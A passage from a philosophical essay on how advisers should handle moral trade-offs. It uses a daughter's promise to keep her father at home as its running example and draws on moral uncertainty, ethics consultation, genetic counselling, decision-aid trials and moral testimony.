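Suppose an adviser accepts the daughter's scores on their original scale, but his credence in the promise-based view is 0.3. The nursing home now scores higher, by 3.5 to 3. He and the daughter agree about the facts, the two views, the scores and the rule, but they reach opposite verdicts because their credences differ.

If the adviser uses his own credences, he tells the person he is advising what he would do given his moral opinions. If he uses hers, he may help her act on a mistake, as he would if he worked out for Bob that Bob shouldn't teach Sue to drive. He could try to estimate what the evidence supports, but his estimate may be no better than hers. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and they expect people to be overconfident about ethics too. Barrett and Schmidt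 (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, observe that moral disagreements often seem reasonable and intractable, so the adviser can't assume that further discussion would lead the two of them to agree.

Some AI researchers use the opinions of a population instead. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) treat credence in a moral theory as the share of people who endorse it, then adjust it to the situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of scarce insulin. Because the robot has little time to predict the consequences, they give utilitarianism less weight when evaluating the option of saving the insulin. The adjustment is sensible, but starting from popularity is harder to justify for personal advice. If 60% of the public held the welfare view, this would be some evidence for it, but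 the daughter could reasonably be more confident than that in the promise-based view.

The daughter can also learn something about the facts from an adviser's moral doubts. Harman describes Betsy, who doesn't know what a red button does. An adviser whose moral views she knows to be sound tells her that he is 90% sure she ought to press it, but that he sees a 10% chance that pressing it would be gravely wrong. Betsy should not press the button, because his doubt suggests that it might do something terrible. If the daughter's adviser says he is 90% sure she should move her father, she could reasonably ask whether his remaining doubt is about promises or about the nursing home.

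She can't learn any of this from a bare verdict. "Keep him at home" could come from an adviser who is certain that promises come first, or from one who thinks they probably don't but that breaking one would be very serious if they did. The adviser also still has to weigh the promise under these rules. In the original example, multiplying credences by scores weighs the promise against welfare at 4 to 3, much as a fixed weight would. If the adviser gives her his credences and scores, she can tell him that he has underestimated how likely the promise is to bind her, or that breaking it wouldn't be twice as bad as leaving her father in danger.

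## Reasons for and against stating a trade-off before acting

Stating a trade-off before anyone acts can prevent mistakes. For example, an adviser who tells the daughter how he weighed her promise gives her a chance to correct him. Supporters of stating trade-offs first can also argue that it respects the person who has to decide, that she owes something to whoever loses by her decision, and that it may help avoid such conflicts in future. Some of these reasons support only noticing the conflict, while others support telling someone about it or letting that person choose.

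### Preventing mistakes

The argument from error runs as follows:

1. A recommendation can be wrong because the adviser has overlooked a value or misjudged how much it matters to the person he is advising.
2. She is more likely to spot the mistake if he tells her which values conflict and what each option gives up than if he tells her only what to do.
3. An adviser ought to guard against a mistake when doing so costs less than the mistake probably would.
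4. Therefore he ought to state the trade-off before she acts, provided that the cost is low enough.

The opening premise is hard to dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning reports that people, including professional philosophers, judge hypothetical cases differently depending on irrelevant details such as the order they read them in. An adviser might have given the daughter different advice if she had begun with her father's last fall and then mentioned the promise.

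Time to think can also change a verdict. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, participants judged dilemmas under a time limit and then could reconsider. When they had to hurry, they gave fewer utilitarian answers (those that favour the best overall outcome) in the dilemmas that caused the most conflict. In dilemmas that didn't involve breaking a moral rule, the share of utilitarian answers rose from 48% to 54% after they reconsidered. The study doesn't show that the later answers were better.

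The argument supports noticing the trade-off in every hard case, because an adviser can't check how much weight he gave to something he overlooked. It supports telling the daughter about the trade-off when she knows something he doesn't, such as what she meant by her promise. It supports handing her the decision only if she would choose better than he would after hearing what was at stake, and she might not. Joseph Raz described Ann, who has to make an important investment decision at the end of a long, stressful day and has a reason not to act on her own assessment because she is too tired to trust it. The daughter may be in the same state if her father wakes her every night.

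### When asking is worth the cost

A person who believes in one right answer may think that an adviser who has found it has no reason to ask anything. But the adviser may be wrong about which answer it is. Suppose that each client has exactly one right option, which depends on how she weighs her values. The right option is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. If the adviser is 70% sure that he knows her weights, the expected value of simply giving his verdict is

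0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

If he states the trade-off and asks, and her answer reveals her weights, she gets 10 minus the burden of asking, which includes time, delay and any distress the conversation causes. Asking is therefore worthwhile if that burden is less than 1.8, which is his chance of being wrong multiplied by the 6 she would lose from a mistake.

| How sure the adviser is | Expected value of a bare verdict | Asking pays if it costs less than |
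|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 98% | 9.88 | 0.12 |

In a hypothetical group of a hundred women in the daughter's circumstances, each woman has one right answer, but it depends on her weights. The nursing home is right for seventy of them and wrong for the other thirty. If the adviser told them all to move their fathers there, the total value of the outcomes would be 820. If he asked each woman for her weights first, the total would be 900, even after subtracting 1 per woman for the asking.

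The calculation also poses a problem for the trade-offs-first view. If the wrong option were worth 9.5 instead of 4, asking would be worth at most 0.25, even to an adviser who had no idea which option was right. So the argument from error gives little reason to ask when the options are nearly equal in value, although people may find those choices the hardest. If the options are on a par, there is no mistake to prevent, and asking needs some other justification.

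The value of asking the daughter also depends on how reliable her answer is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often find nothing to say when asked to defend their moral intuitions. Suppose her answer leads to the right option only 85% of the time. Following it then has an expected value of 9.1 before subtracting any drawbacks of asking, so an adviser who is 70% sure should ask only if those drawbacks total at most 0.9. An adviser who is 90% sure would do better to trust his own judgment than to simply follow her answer, though he could still use it as evidence.

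Advisers can also be as overconfident as the people in the research that MacAskill and colleagues cite. An adviser who felt 98% sure but was wrong 30% of the time would value asking a question at no more than 0.12, when its actual value was up to 1.8.

### Respect for the person who decides

An adviser who was certain to be right would have no mistakes to prevent. The argument from respect would still apply to him:

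1. The daughter is a competent adult who has to carry out the decision and live with it.
2. If an adviser recommends an option without saying what it gives up, he ranks her values for her without her knowledge.
3. Doing this to a competent adult treats her as if she couldn't judge for herself, which is disrespectful.
4. Therefore he ought to state the trade-off to her before she acts.

The argument's weak point is its claim that he ranks her values without her knowledge. If she has been lying awake over the promise for a month, she knows what she would be giving up, and he conceals nothing from her by saying "Move him." The argument is strongest when she hasn't noticed one side of the conflict, for example because she has never considered that her own health counts.

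Respect for the daughter is a reason to tell her about the trade-off, and it also gives her a claim to make the choice herself. But she might say that she can't think any more and ask what he would do. If he refused to answer because the choice ought to be hers, he would override her judgement about how to decide. Respect therefore supports offering her the choice but not requiring her to make it.

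Some philosophers would object if she went further and relied on moral deference, which means accepting a moral judgement because someone else makes it, without grasping the reasons for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doubt that anyone can properly surrender their moral judgement to a group comes from the Kantian tradition. In the same encyclopedia's account, people may still be able to take one another's moral testimony into account even if deference is ruled out. The daughter could therefore treat "Move him" as evidence rather than as an order.

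The father's values matter too. If he is still competent, respecting him requires telling him what each option involves, and an adviser who leaves the whole choice to his daughter may be overlooking him.

### What is owed to whoever loses

If the daughter moves her father, he loses the home that she promised he could stay in. One can build a different argument on what she then owes him:

1. Someone who overrides another person's claim owes him an honest account of why.
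2. An honest account states the reasons she actually acted on, including what she set against his claim.
3. She can't have acted on a judgement about his claim if she never noticed it.
4. Therefore she ought to notice the trade-off before she acts, and she ought to tell him about it.

This is why she has to notice the promise before she moves him. Suppose she moves him without thinking of the promise, then remembers it a month later and works out why breaking it was justified. Her explanation might be a good defence of the move, but it would not be why she moved him.

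Telling him before she acts, rather than afterwards, gives him a chance to reply. He may release her from the promise, or explain that his real fear is sharing a room with a stranger. This argument supports his right to a hearing and a reason, but not a right to make the choice himself. It also doesn't depend on moral residue, since she can owe him an explanation even if she has nothing to feel guilty about.

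An adviser should tell the daughter enough for her to explain the decision to her father, which she could hardly do if the adviser said only "Move him." If her father can no longer follow an explanation, she may owe one to whoever speaks for him, such as a brother who opposed the move.

### Nussbaum's tragic question

Nussbaum wants people to ask the tragic question, whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing, partly because of what they can do about the answer later. One can set out her argument like this:

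1. Some choices leave people with no option that is free from serious moral wrongdoing.
2. Such choices often arise from social arrangements that people could change.
3. Facing the tragic question helps people think about how to change those arrangements, while asking only what to do tends to hide the need for change.
4. Therefore people ought to ask the tragic question as well, where it is pertinent.

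Nussbaum criticizes cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the benefits of each option and subtracts the costs. She accepts that it helps people decide what to do, but argues that they can't use it to pose or answer the tragic question, and that it often hides a tragic situation by making it seem that there is nothing else to ask.

Suppose a local authority compares home care with nursing homes and correctly finds that nursing homes are safer and cheaper for men like the father. It could record this as a success without noting that families had to break their promises. Someone who asked the tragic question would ask why nobody had provided night carers. Nussbaum applies her argument to citizens' basic entitlements, of the kind a constitution might guarantee, and help at night would be a modest example.

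A defender of cost-benefit analysis could reply that the authority did its analysis badly. If it had counted broken promises as a loss and included a night-care service among the options, the service might have come out best. That is a fair reply, but people have to recognise a broken promise as a loss before they can count it, and asking the tragic question helps them notice such losses.

People who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist will reject the opening premise, but they can still accept a weaker version of the argument. Even if the daughter does nothing wrong by moving her father, the choice hurts them both so much that people have good reason to spare other families from having to make it.

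The argument supports noticing the trade-off and telling others about it, but the people who most need to hear are those who can change the arrangements, such as managers, legislators and voters. The daughter can't set up a night-care service this week, though she could decide never to ask her own children for the same promise. Raising the question a year after she acts would work almost as well as raising it beforehand, and the pattern may be easier to see across many families. The argument therefore gives only weak support to a duty to state the trade-off before acting.

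### "One thought too many"

Bernard Williams made a well-known objection to moral reflection in the wrong place. He discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to move him.

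The father might be hurt in the same way if he learned that his daughter had written a list to weigh her promise against her free evenings. If love ought to move her directly, an adviser who gets her to write such a list may damage the relationship he is trying to help.

The best reply is that the daughter's love gives her reasons both to keep her word and to get her father away from the stairs, so it doesn't settle what she should do. Thinking hard about which matters more to him is part of loving him. Williams's husband has no such conflict, since everything he feels for his wife favours saving her.

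The husband can still be sensitive to other duties without thinking about them. If he could reach his wife only by pushing a child into the water, a decent man would stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuel Scheffler suggests that a duty can play a part in someone's reasoning merely because, if he had recognised it, he would have acted on it unless he thought something overrode it.

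The objection does show that an adviser shouldn't always bring up a trade-off that someone is already tacitly aware of. It would be offensive to ask the husband whether he had considered what he would give up by saving his wife. It would be almost as bad to ask a daughter whose father is safe and content at home whether she had considered what she gives up for him.

### How observers judge people who hesitate

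Experiments suggest that people condemn hesitation in some choices and expect it in others. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied sacred values, which a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods. They define a taboo trade-off as weighing a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. In a tragic trade-off, two sacred values conflict, such as one person's life and another's.

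In one experiment, 228 participants read about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two equally sick boys, Johnny, aged five, and another aged six. In the taboo version, he could save Johnny with a transplant costing $1 million or spend the money on things such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In each version, half the participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. The others read that he found it very difficult and decided only after much time and thought. The researchers also varied his choice, making eight combinations in all.

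Participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined several of the ratings into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

| | Quick and easy decision | Slow and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation made observers angrier at Robert when he was choosing between Johnny's life and money, but less angry when he was choosing between two children's lives. They were least angry (1.51) when he quickly chose Johnny over the money, and angriest (5.71) when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs. The reported averages imply a score of about 3.4 when he thought for a long time and then saved Johnny, so deliberating about the money counted against him even when he did what most people thought was right. When he had to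 choose between two boys, which one he saved made almost no difference to observers' anger.

Participants who had read about the taboo trade-off were also keener to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, averaging 4.88 out of 7 against 4.06. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people feel tainted by merely thinking about such a trade-off and want to reaffirm their values. They acknowledge that the story may instead have made the need for organs seem more urgent.

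We can't tell from the experiment whether observers objected to the time Robert took or to his having felt tempted, because his quick decisions were always easy and his slow ones always difficult. A study of everyday honesty suggests that observers care about what hesitation reveals. *Replication of Study 'How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character'* (Garza-Elorduy, 2024) recounts how Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro had 119 people judge two men who each found a wallet full of cash. People thought better of a man who returned it at once than of one who returned it after long deliberation, and worse of a man who pocketed it at once than of one who agonised first. The researchers' explanation was that a quick decision seems more certain and so reveals more about a person's motives.

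Other studies have tested the distinction between taboo and tragic trade-offs on people who make the choice themselves, so they aren't direct replications. *Taboo or tragic* (2008) predicts that people will feel more conflict and less confidence in a tragic trade-off, because a taboo one lets them avoid violating any moral principle. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make a choice easier, because people refuse to trade them. In their two experiments, how difficult people found a decision and how bad they felt about it followed different patterns.

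Demaree-Cotton and Kahane review studies by Everett and colleagues and by Uhlmann and colleagues in which people judged those willing to trade one sacred value for another to be untrustworthy and immoral. People may give an adviser some credit for taking time over a tragic choice but still trust him less for being willing to make the trade.

None of this shows which trade-offs people ought to weigh. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, student political activists judged whether people should be allowed to trade things such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly objected. A hospital also has to decide how to spend its money whether or not observers like it, and $1 million of equipment may save other children.

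Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The new description may have helped them see what was at stake, or it may have misled them. An adviser's wording can affect the daughter in the same way. If he describes her choice as one between her promise and her father's safety, she will probably feel entitled to take her time. If he describes it as one between her promise and her savings, she may be ashamed of having thought about it, even though the cost of care is a real consideration.

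### Silenced considerations

John McDowell's objection concerns what a trade-off should contain. He argued that when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, some of the reasons for acting otherwise are "silenced", meaning they aren't reasons at all in that situation, whereas an outweighed reason still counts for something. A virtuous person who could make money by betraying a friend doesn't count the money as a reason for betrayal, so she doesn't weigh it against the friendship.

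Suppose the daughter will inherit her father's house, which will be worth more if she can empty and repair it soon. An adviser who listed this as an advantage of moving him would be treating it as something for her to weigh, even if he added that it mattered very little. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane make a related point about the child who collapses in the street. Someone who later called the situation a dilemma because he had promised a friend a cappuccino would sound ridiculous and even "sinister".

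If McDowell is right, the objection limits which considerations an adviser should list, but it doesn't show that he should list none. Neither the promise nor the father's safety stops the other from being a reason. A daughter who saw no reason to keep her word, or no reason to worry about the stairs, would be missing something.

People also disagree about which considerations are silenced. Some would say that a loving daughter doesn't count her own health when her father needs her, and others would find that monstrous. If the adviser holds the first view and leaves her health out, he has settled a serious moral question without telling her. He can leave out the price of the house with little risk, but when reasonable people would disagree about whether something counts, he should mention it and let her reject it.

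Raz gave a less demanding explanation of why some considerations shouldn't enter into a decision. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even though they still exist. If the daughter meant to promise never to move her father merely because it was easier for her, the promise may exclude her convenience but not his safety or her health. An adviser would have to ask her what she meant.

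### Emergencies

Stating a trade-off takes time, which a driver who has to swerve doesn't have. Suppose the daughter calls because her father has collapsed, and each minute of delay makes the outcome worse by 0.5 on the scale used earlier. A four-minute conversation would make it worse by 2. An adviser who is only 70% sure that she should call an ambulance should still tell her to call one, because asking first would improve the expected outcome by at most 1.8.

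This is a decisive objection to the claim that people must always state the trade-off before acting. A supporter can accept it and require a statement only when there is time, which also follows from the argument from error. A supporter can add that many emergencies are foreseeable. The daughter and her father could discuss now what she should do if he breaks a hip, so she doesn't have to raise the subject in an ambulance.

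Delay also matters when there is no emergency, because it favours the current arrangement. While the daughter decides, her father remains at home, with the dangers that home care involves. An adviser who encourages her to take as long as she needs is therefore favouring home care, even if he means to leave the question open. He should tell her so and suggest a date by which to decide.

### "It's complicated"

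An adviser can also state a trade-off to avoid giving an opinion. If he tells someone that the choice is complicated and that only they can make it, nobody can blame him for the result. He may also present two options as evenly matched when one is clearly better.

The additive model shows how this can mislead. On the original scores, keeping the father at home wins only if the promise has more than 0.375 of the total weight. Suppose the daughter can't give an exact weight but is sure it lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The nursing home then leads by at least 0.12 throughout that range. If the adviser told her that the answer depended on how much the promise mattered to her, he would be wrong, because no weight she considers possible would change the result.

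A supporter of the trade-offs-first view can reply that this adviser has described the trade-off badly, because an accurate description would show that one option is much better. The adviser could say, "From what you've told me, moving him is clearly better. You will be breaking your promise, and he may be angry with you for a long time." That tells her what she is giving up without implying that the options are close.

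The reply justifies stating the trade-off, but not a general policy of leaving the choice to the client. An adviser who always does that and never says what he thinks is withholding something she may need, particularly if he has seen many families in her position. When he does find a choice close, he should be able to say what would decide it. For the daughter, that might be a night carer, or her father releasing her from her promise. If the adviser can't name anything that would change the answer, she has reason to suspect that he hasn't thought about it enough or is keeping his opinion to himself.

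## How human advisers handle hard moral cases

Medicine has had to turn these arguments into working rules, because doctors, patients and relatives often disagree about what should be done and someone has to act anyway. Professional bodies have decided when advisers may give their own opinions, and researchers have tested some ways of helping people choose.

### Ethics consultation

Clinical ethics consultation is a service that patients, relatives or staff can call on when values conflict in a patient's care. It developed from hospital ethics committees, which the New Jersey Supreme Court endorsed in 1976 in the case of Karen Quinlan, an unconscious young woman whose father wanted doctors to turn off her ventilator. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* (Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi, 2018) describes a "hard" and a "soft" style of consultation. A hard consultant recommends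 the best course of action, as a medical specialist would, while a soft consultant mediates, helping the people involved reach their own solution.

Both styles go wrong when taken to extremes. A consultant who dictates replaces the values of the people entitled to decide with his own. One who only brokers agreement has no grounds to object when people agree on something wrong. If the daughter, her brother and a ward doctor all agreed to tell her father that he was going home and then drive him to a nursing home, a pure broker would count that as a success.

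The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which publishes standards for ethics consultation, rejects both extremes. Anita Tarzian, who led a later revision, explains in *Core competencies for ethics consultations* that the society's 1998 standards deliberately didn't endorse "a pure facilitation model". ASBH calls its approach ethics facilitation. The consultant identifies the ethical question, reads the records and relevant policies, and asks everyone involved about the facts and what matters to them. She then works out which options are ethically acceptable, gives a reason for each, and helps the parties choose among them. She tells them what is at stake and leaves the choice to them, but only within limits she helped set.

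### When a consultant may recommend

The review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed* allows consultants to make several kinds of recommendations. The most common concern procedure, such as assessing whether a patient can make his own decisions or holding another family meeting in a week. Consultants should also recommend against an unethical proposal. If only one of the proposed courses is ethically justifiable, they should explain why the others aren't. But when several courses are acceptable, ASBH warns them to be careful about recommending one. The society has since published the edition as *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultation*.

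ASBH's position on that last situation has changed. According to Gasparetto and colleagues, the 1998 edition let consultants give a personal moral opinion if they justified it and labelled it as their own. The 2011 edition treated recommending one of several justified options as unacceptably authoritarian.

Suppose the daughter's father is in hospital after a fall and a nurse asks for a consultation before he goes home. The consultant would rule out deceiving him and ask who has the authority to decide, which ASBH recommends when people can't agree. A competent, well-informed patient may refuse any treatment, even if his family objects, so if the father is still competent, he can presumably refuse a nursing home too. But he can't decide that his daughter will keep looking after him. The daughter's question about "moving him" therefore contains two decisions, and only the one about whether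 she keeps caring for him is clearly hers.

In its draft, ASBH describes the best decision as one that fits the patient's values and the doctors' medical judgement, within legal and institutional limits. This resembles the single-verdict view with the patient's values fixed and everyone else's left out. ASBH tells consultants to attend to the interests of everyone involved, but its description of the best decision doesn't mention the daughter's health. That omission hardly matters when a patient is choosing between two drugs, but it matters a great deal when the patient's preferred option depends on another person's unpaid work.

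Gasparetto and colleagues think consultants should be less reticent. They say consultants should treat the parties fairly and be open about their arguments, but cannot be neutral about values or about what happens to the patient. When several courses of action are well founded, they say, a consultant may offer her own opinion for discussion, as nonbinding advice. ASBH worries that a frightened family may not hear it as optional, since it is hard to separate educating people from influencing them unduly. Both concerns are reasonable, and a consultant can partly address them by waiting to give her opinion until the family has spoken.

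People also differ in whether they want a recommendation. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* compares consultations with and without a recommendation at a single university hospital. Physicians were especially likely to want one. People asked for one less often when relatives attended the meeting or when personal conflicts were involved. This may be because a doctor who has to write an order that night needs an answer more than relatives who have to keep living together.

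### Four models of doctor and patient

Most patients never meet an ethics consultant, so the advice they get depends on how their own doctors understand their role. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel distinguished four views of that role, which differ mainly in what they assume about the patient's values. The last column applies each model to the daughter.

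| Model | The patient's values | What the doctor does | What an adviser might tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share objective standards of what is best | Selects the best treatment and encourages the patient to accept it | "He needs to be in a nursing home. I'll arrange it." |
| Informative | The patient already knows them | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice | "Here are his chances of another fall in each place." |
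| Interpretive | They are unclear or in conflict | Helps the patient work out what she values and which treatment fits | "What did you mean when you promised?" |
| Deliberative | They are open to revision through discussion | Argues for the health-related values that seem most worthwhile, without coercion | "I think you are giving your own health too little weight." |

The informative model suits someone whose values are fixed. A woman with early breast cancer may have a choice between having the breast removed and having only the tumour removed, followed by radiotherapy, with equal chances of survival. If she knows how much she would mind losing the breast and how much she would mind weeks of radiotherapy, she needs little more than the facts. The daughter already has most of the facts but doesn't know how much her promise counts, so an adviser who gives her only statistics about falls doesn't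 help her decide.

An interpretive adviser would help her find out what she already believes about the promise. His advice could be correct by her values even if those values were mistaken. A deliberative adviser may also tell her that she is mistaken. The Emanuels preferred the deliberative model, partly because they thought autonomy involves reflecting on one's values and revising them as well as acting on them. They considered the objection that doctors have no special knowledge of which values matter most. The objection is serious, because medical training teaches doctors about the risk of falls but very little about the ethics of promises. But a deliberative adviser gives arguments, which the daughter can judge without treating him as an authority on ethics. She can't do that with a paternalistic adviser, because he gives her only his conclusion.

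### Non-directive genetic counselling

Genetic counsellors went further than most doctors in refusing to recommend a choice. Under the ideal of non-directive counselling, a counsellor explains a couple's risk of having a child with an inherited condition and helps them think about it, but doesn't advise them whether to conceive, have a test or end a pregnancy. The ideal drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought therapists should help clients find their own solutions. It also separated the new profession from eugenics, whose supporters had pressured and sometimes forced people not to have children.

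The British geneticist Angus Clarke doubted that genetic counsellors could be non-directive. In *Is Non-directive Genetic Counselling Possible?* (1991), he argued that offering a prenatal test implies a recommendation to accept it, and tacitly a recommendation to end the pregnancy if the result is bad. Susan Michie and colleagues (1997) analysed transcripts of genetic consultations and found that counsellors regularly gave advice and evaluated the options.

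Clarke's argument shows that an adviser can influence a decision just by choosing which options to list. If a social worker brings the daughter brochures for three nursing homes and none for night carers, she has steered the daughter without recommending anything. This is still better than telling the daughter what to do, because people can resist a slanted list more easily than an instruction from a professional. The adviser should say which options she has left out and why.

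Another criticism is that refusing to advise can amount to abandoning someone. A couple who have understood everything may still ask the counsellor what she would do, and an answer such as "How do you feel about that?" doesn't help them. Neutrality also suits some parts of genetics poorly. Nobody expects a doctor to be neutral about whether a man with a high inherited risk of bowel cancer should be screened. Neutrality is easier to defend for reproductive choices, where reasonable people disagree about the values involved and where the state has a history of imposing its own.

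### What decision aids achieve

Researchers have tested some of these ideas in trials of decision aids. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that states the decision a patient faces, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps her work out which matter most to her. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), the latest Cochrane review on the subject, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions and compared decision aids with usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing.

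Several outcomes concern decisional conflict, which is how unsure a person feels about a choice, including how uninformed they feel and how unclear they are about their values. Researchers usually score it from 0 to 100. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice matches informed values | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | 9,377 |
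| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | 25,492 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 | 7,796 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 | 12,104 |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | 11,880 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 | 4,348 |
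| Regret about the decision | No clear difference (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | 3,707 |

Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* reports only moderate confidence in the top row, because few of the trials measured the match between choices and values, and high confidence in the other rows. Using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by about a minute and a half, and using one beforehand made no clear difference. So for ordinary medical decisions, telling people what they would give up with each option takes little time and doesn't seem to leave them with more regret.

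These trials test information and help in clarifying values together. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, tried to isolate the effect of the latter. They reviewed 33 articles on randomised trials of 43 explicit methods, which are exercises, such as ranking outcomes or filling in a worksheet, meant to help a patient work out what matters to her. The control groups did no such exercise, but they typically received an organised description of the benefits and harms.

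The exercises reduced choices that went against a person's stated values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) across the 11 studies that counted such choices. In the 14 trials with complete data, decisional conflict fell by 0.20 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.29), which is usually considered a small effect. The two reviews measured different things in different trials, but together they suggest that clear information accounts for more of the benefit than the exercises do.

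Witteman and colleagues compared the methods that made users indicate what they would give up to get something else with those that didn't. They found no significant difference in how well choices matched values or in decisional conflict. This doesn't support the trade-offs-first view, insofar as that view assumes that confronting a trade-off is what helps. It also doesn't show that people are just as well off without hearing about trade-offs, because the control groups had usually read about the benefits and harms too. With so few studies, the analysis could also have missed a modest difference.

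The most successful method was multicriteria decision analysis, which works much like the additive model of the daughter's choice. The patient rates how much each feature matters to her, and a program calculates which option best fits those ratings. Witteman and colleagues point out that this method may have done better partly because it resembles the measure of success. The program shows people which option matches their stated values, and the researchers then count how many chose it. If the daughter gave her promise half the weight, the program would rank keeping her father at home first. If she then kept him at home, the researchers would count her choice as a success, even if she had entered that weight out of guilt and would have withdrawn it the next day.

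Clarifying values can also do harm. In one of the trials, which involved 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer, structured discussions about end-of-life care improved communication about future care, but they increased distress and had no effect on decisional conflict. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found that a values exercise improved the match between people's choices and values, although people felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

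None of these outcomes measures whether a choice was morally correct. A son who cares only about his inheritance could understand every option for his mother, feel no conflict and choose in line with his values. This gap matters less in most of the trials, because people are choosing mainly for themselves. When a man decides whether to have a prostate test, for example, matching his own values comes close to making his choice a good one. But the daughter is choosing for her father, so her choice could match her values perfectly and still wrong him.

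### A trial of ethics consultation

Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) tested ethics consultation in the intensive care units of seven American hospitals. They enrolled 551 adults whose care had led, or was about to lead, to a conflict over values, for example because relatives wanted aggressive treatment that the staff considered futile. They randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered a consultation and 273 to receive usual care. The consultants discussed the options with the people involved and either helped carry out an agreement or looked for ways to resolve the dispute.

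The main comparison covered only patients who died before leaving hospital. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial* gives the averages:

| Average days before death | Offered consultation | Usual care | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 | −2.95 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 | −1.44 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 | −1.70 |
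| Receiving artificial nutrition or hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 | −1.03, not statistically significant |

About 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives interviewed agreed that the consultations had helped. However, 67 of the patients offered a consultation never had one, and 77 in the usual-care group did. This kind of mixing usually makes a real effect look smaller.

Comparing only the patients who died creates a more serious problem. In the consultation group 173 patients died, against 156 in the other, a difference of about five percentage points. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Uday Nanavaty, the physician who wrote the commentary for Relias Media, suspected that the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. If consultations led to earlier deaths among patients who would otherwise have left hospital alive, the patients who died in the two groups would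 not be comparable, and the shorter stays in the consultation group would not show that consultations had worked.

In a later trial, reported in *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (2013), Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues sent an ethicist to patients because they had been in intensive care for five days. The results were less encouraging, as stays didn't get shorter and patients didn't receive less treatment. Consultation may help more when people are already in conflict, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

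Even a clear reduction wouldn't show that the consultants gave morally better advice. Schneiderman and his colleagues regarded treatment that ended in death as probably of no benefit, which may be right for most of these patients. But three more days on a ventilator may give a son time to arrive from abroad. Nanavaty recalled a dying woman's mother, who accepted that her daughter would die and asked why anyone was in a hurry to withdraw care.

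ASBH has proposed judging consultations partly by their "ethicality". According to *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, the society means agreement with established ethical standards, although the term sounds closer to moral correctness. One example is the standard that doctors should tell patients about errors that seriously harmed them. ASBH itself describes this standard as relatively new, so a consultant who advised silence before it took hold could have scored well on ethicality.

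### Relying on someone else's moral judgement

Many philosophers find it odd for the daughter to believe that she ought to break her promise merely because an adviser told her so, even if the adviser knows the right answer. Yet people often accept facts on trust. She trusts a pharmacist about the dose of her father's tablets, for example, without understanding the chemistry. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Guy Fletcher, who observed that taking a moral view purely on trust troubles people more than taking a factual one that way.

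Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, surveys possible explanations, including that there is no moral knowledge to pass on or that testimony can't transmit it. Her own explanation grants that people can get moral knowledge from one another. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she described Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises a moral question. Instead of thinking about it, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills thinks Eleanor may now know that it is wrong but doesn't understand why.

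Her argument, applied to the daughter, runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand why she ought to move her father, the daughter must be able to follow and give the explanation, and to draw the right conclusion in similar cases.
2. Accepting "Move him" on trust doesn't give her these abilities.
3. She needs them to act for the right reasons, to justify herself to others and to be a good person.
4. Therefore she has strong reason to work the question out instead of taking the answer on trust.

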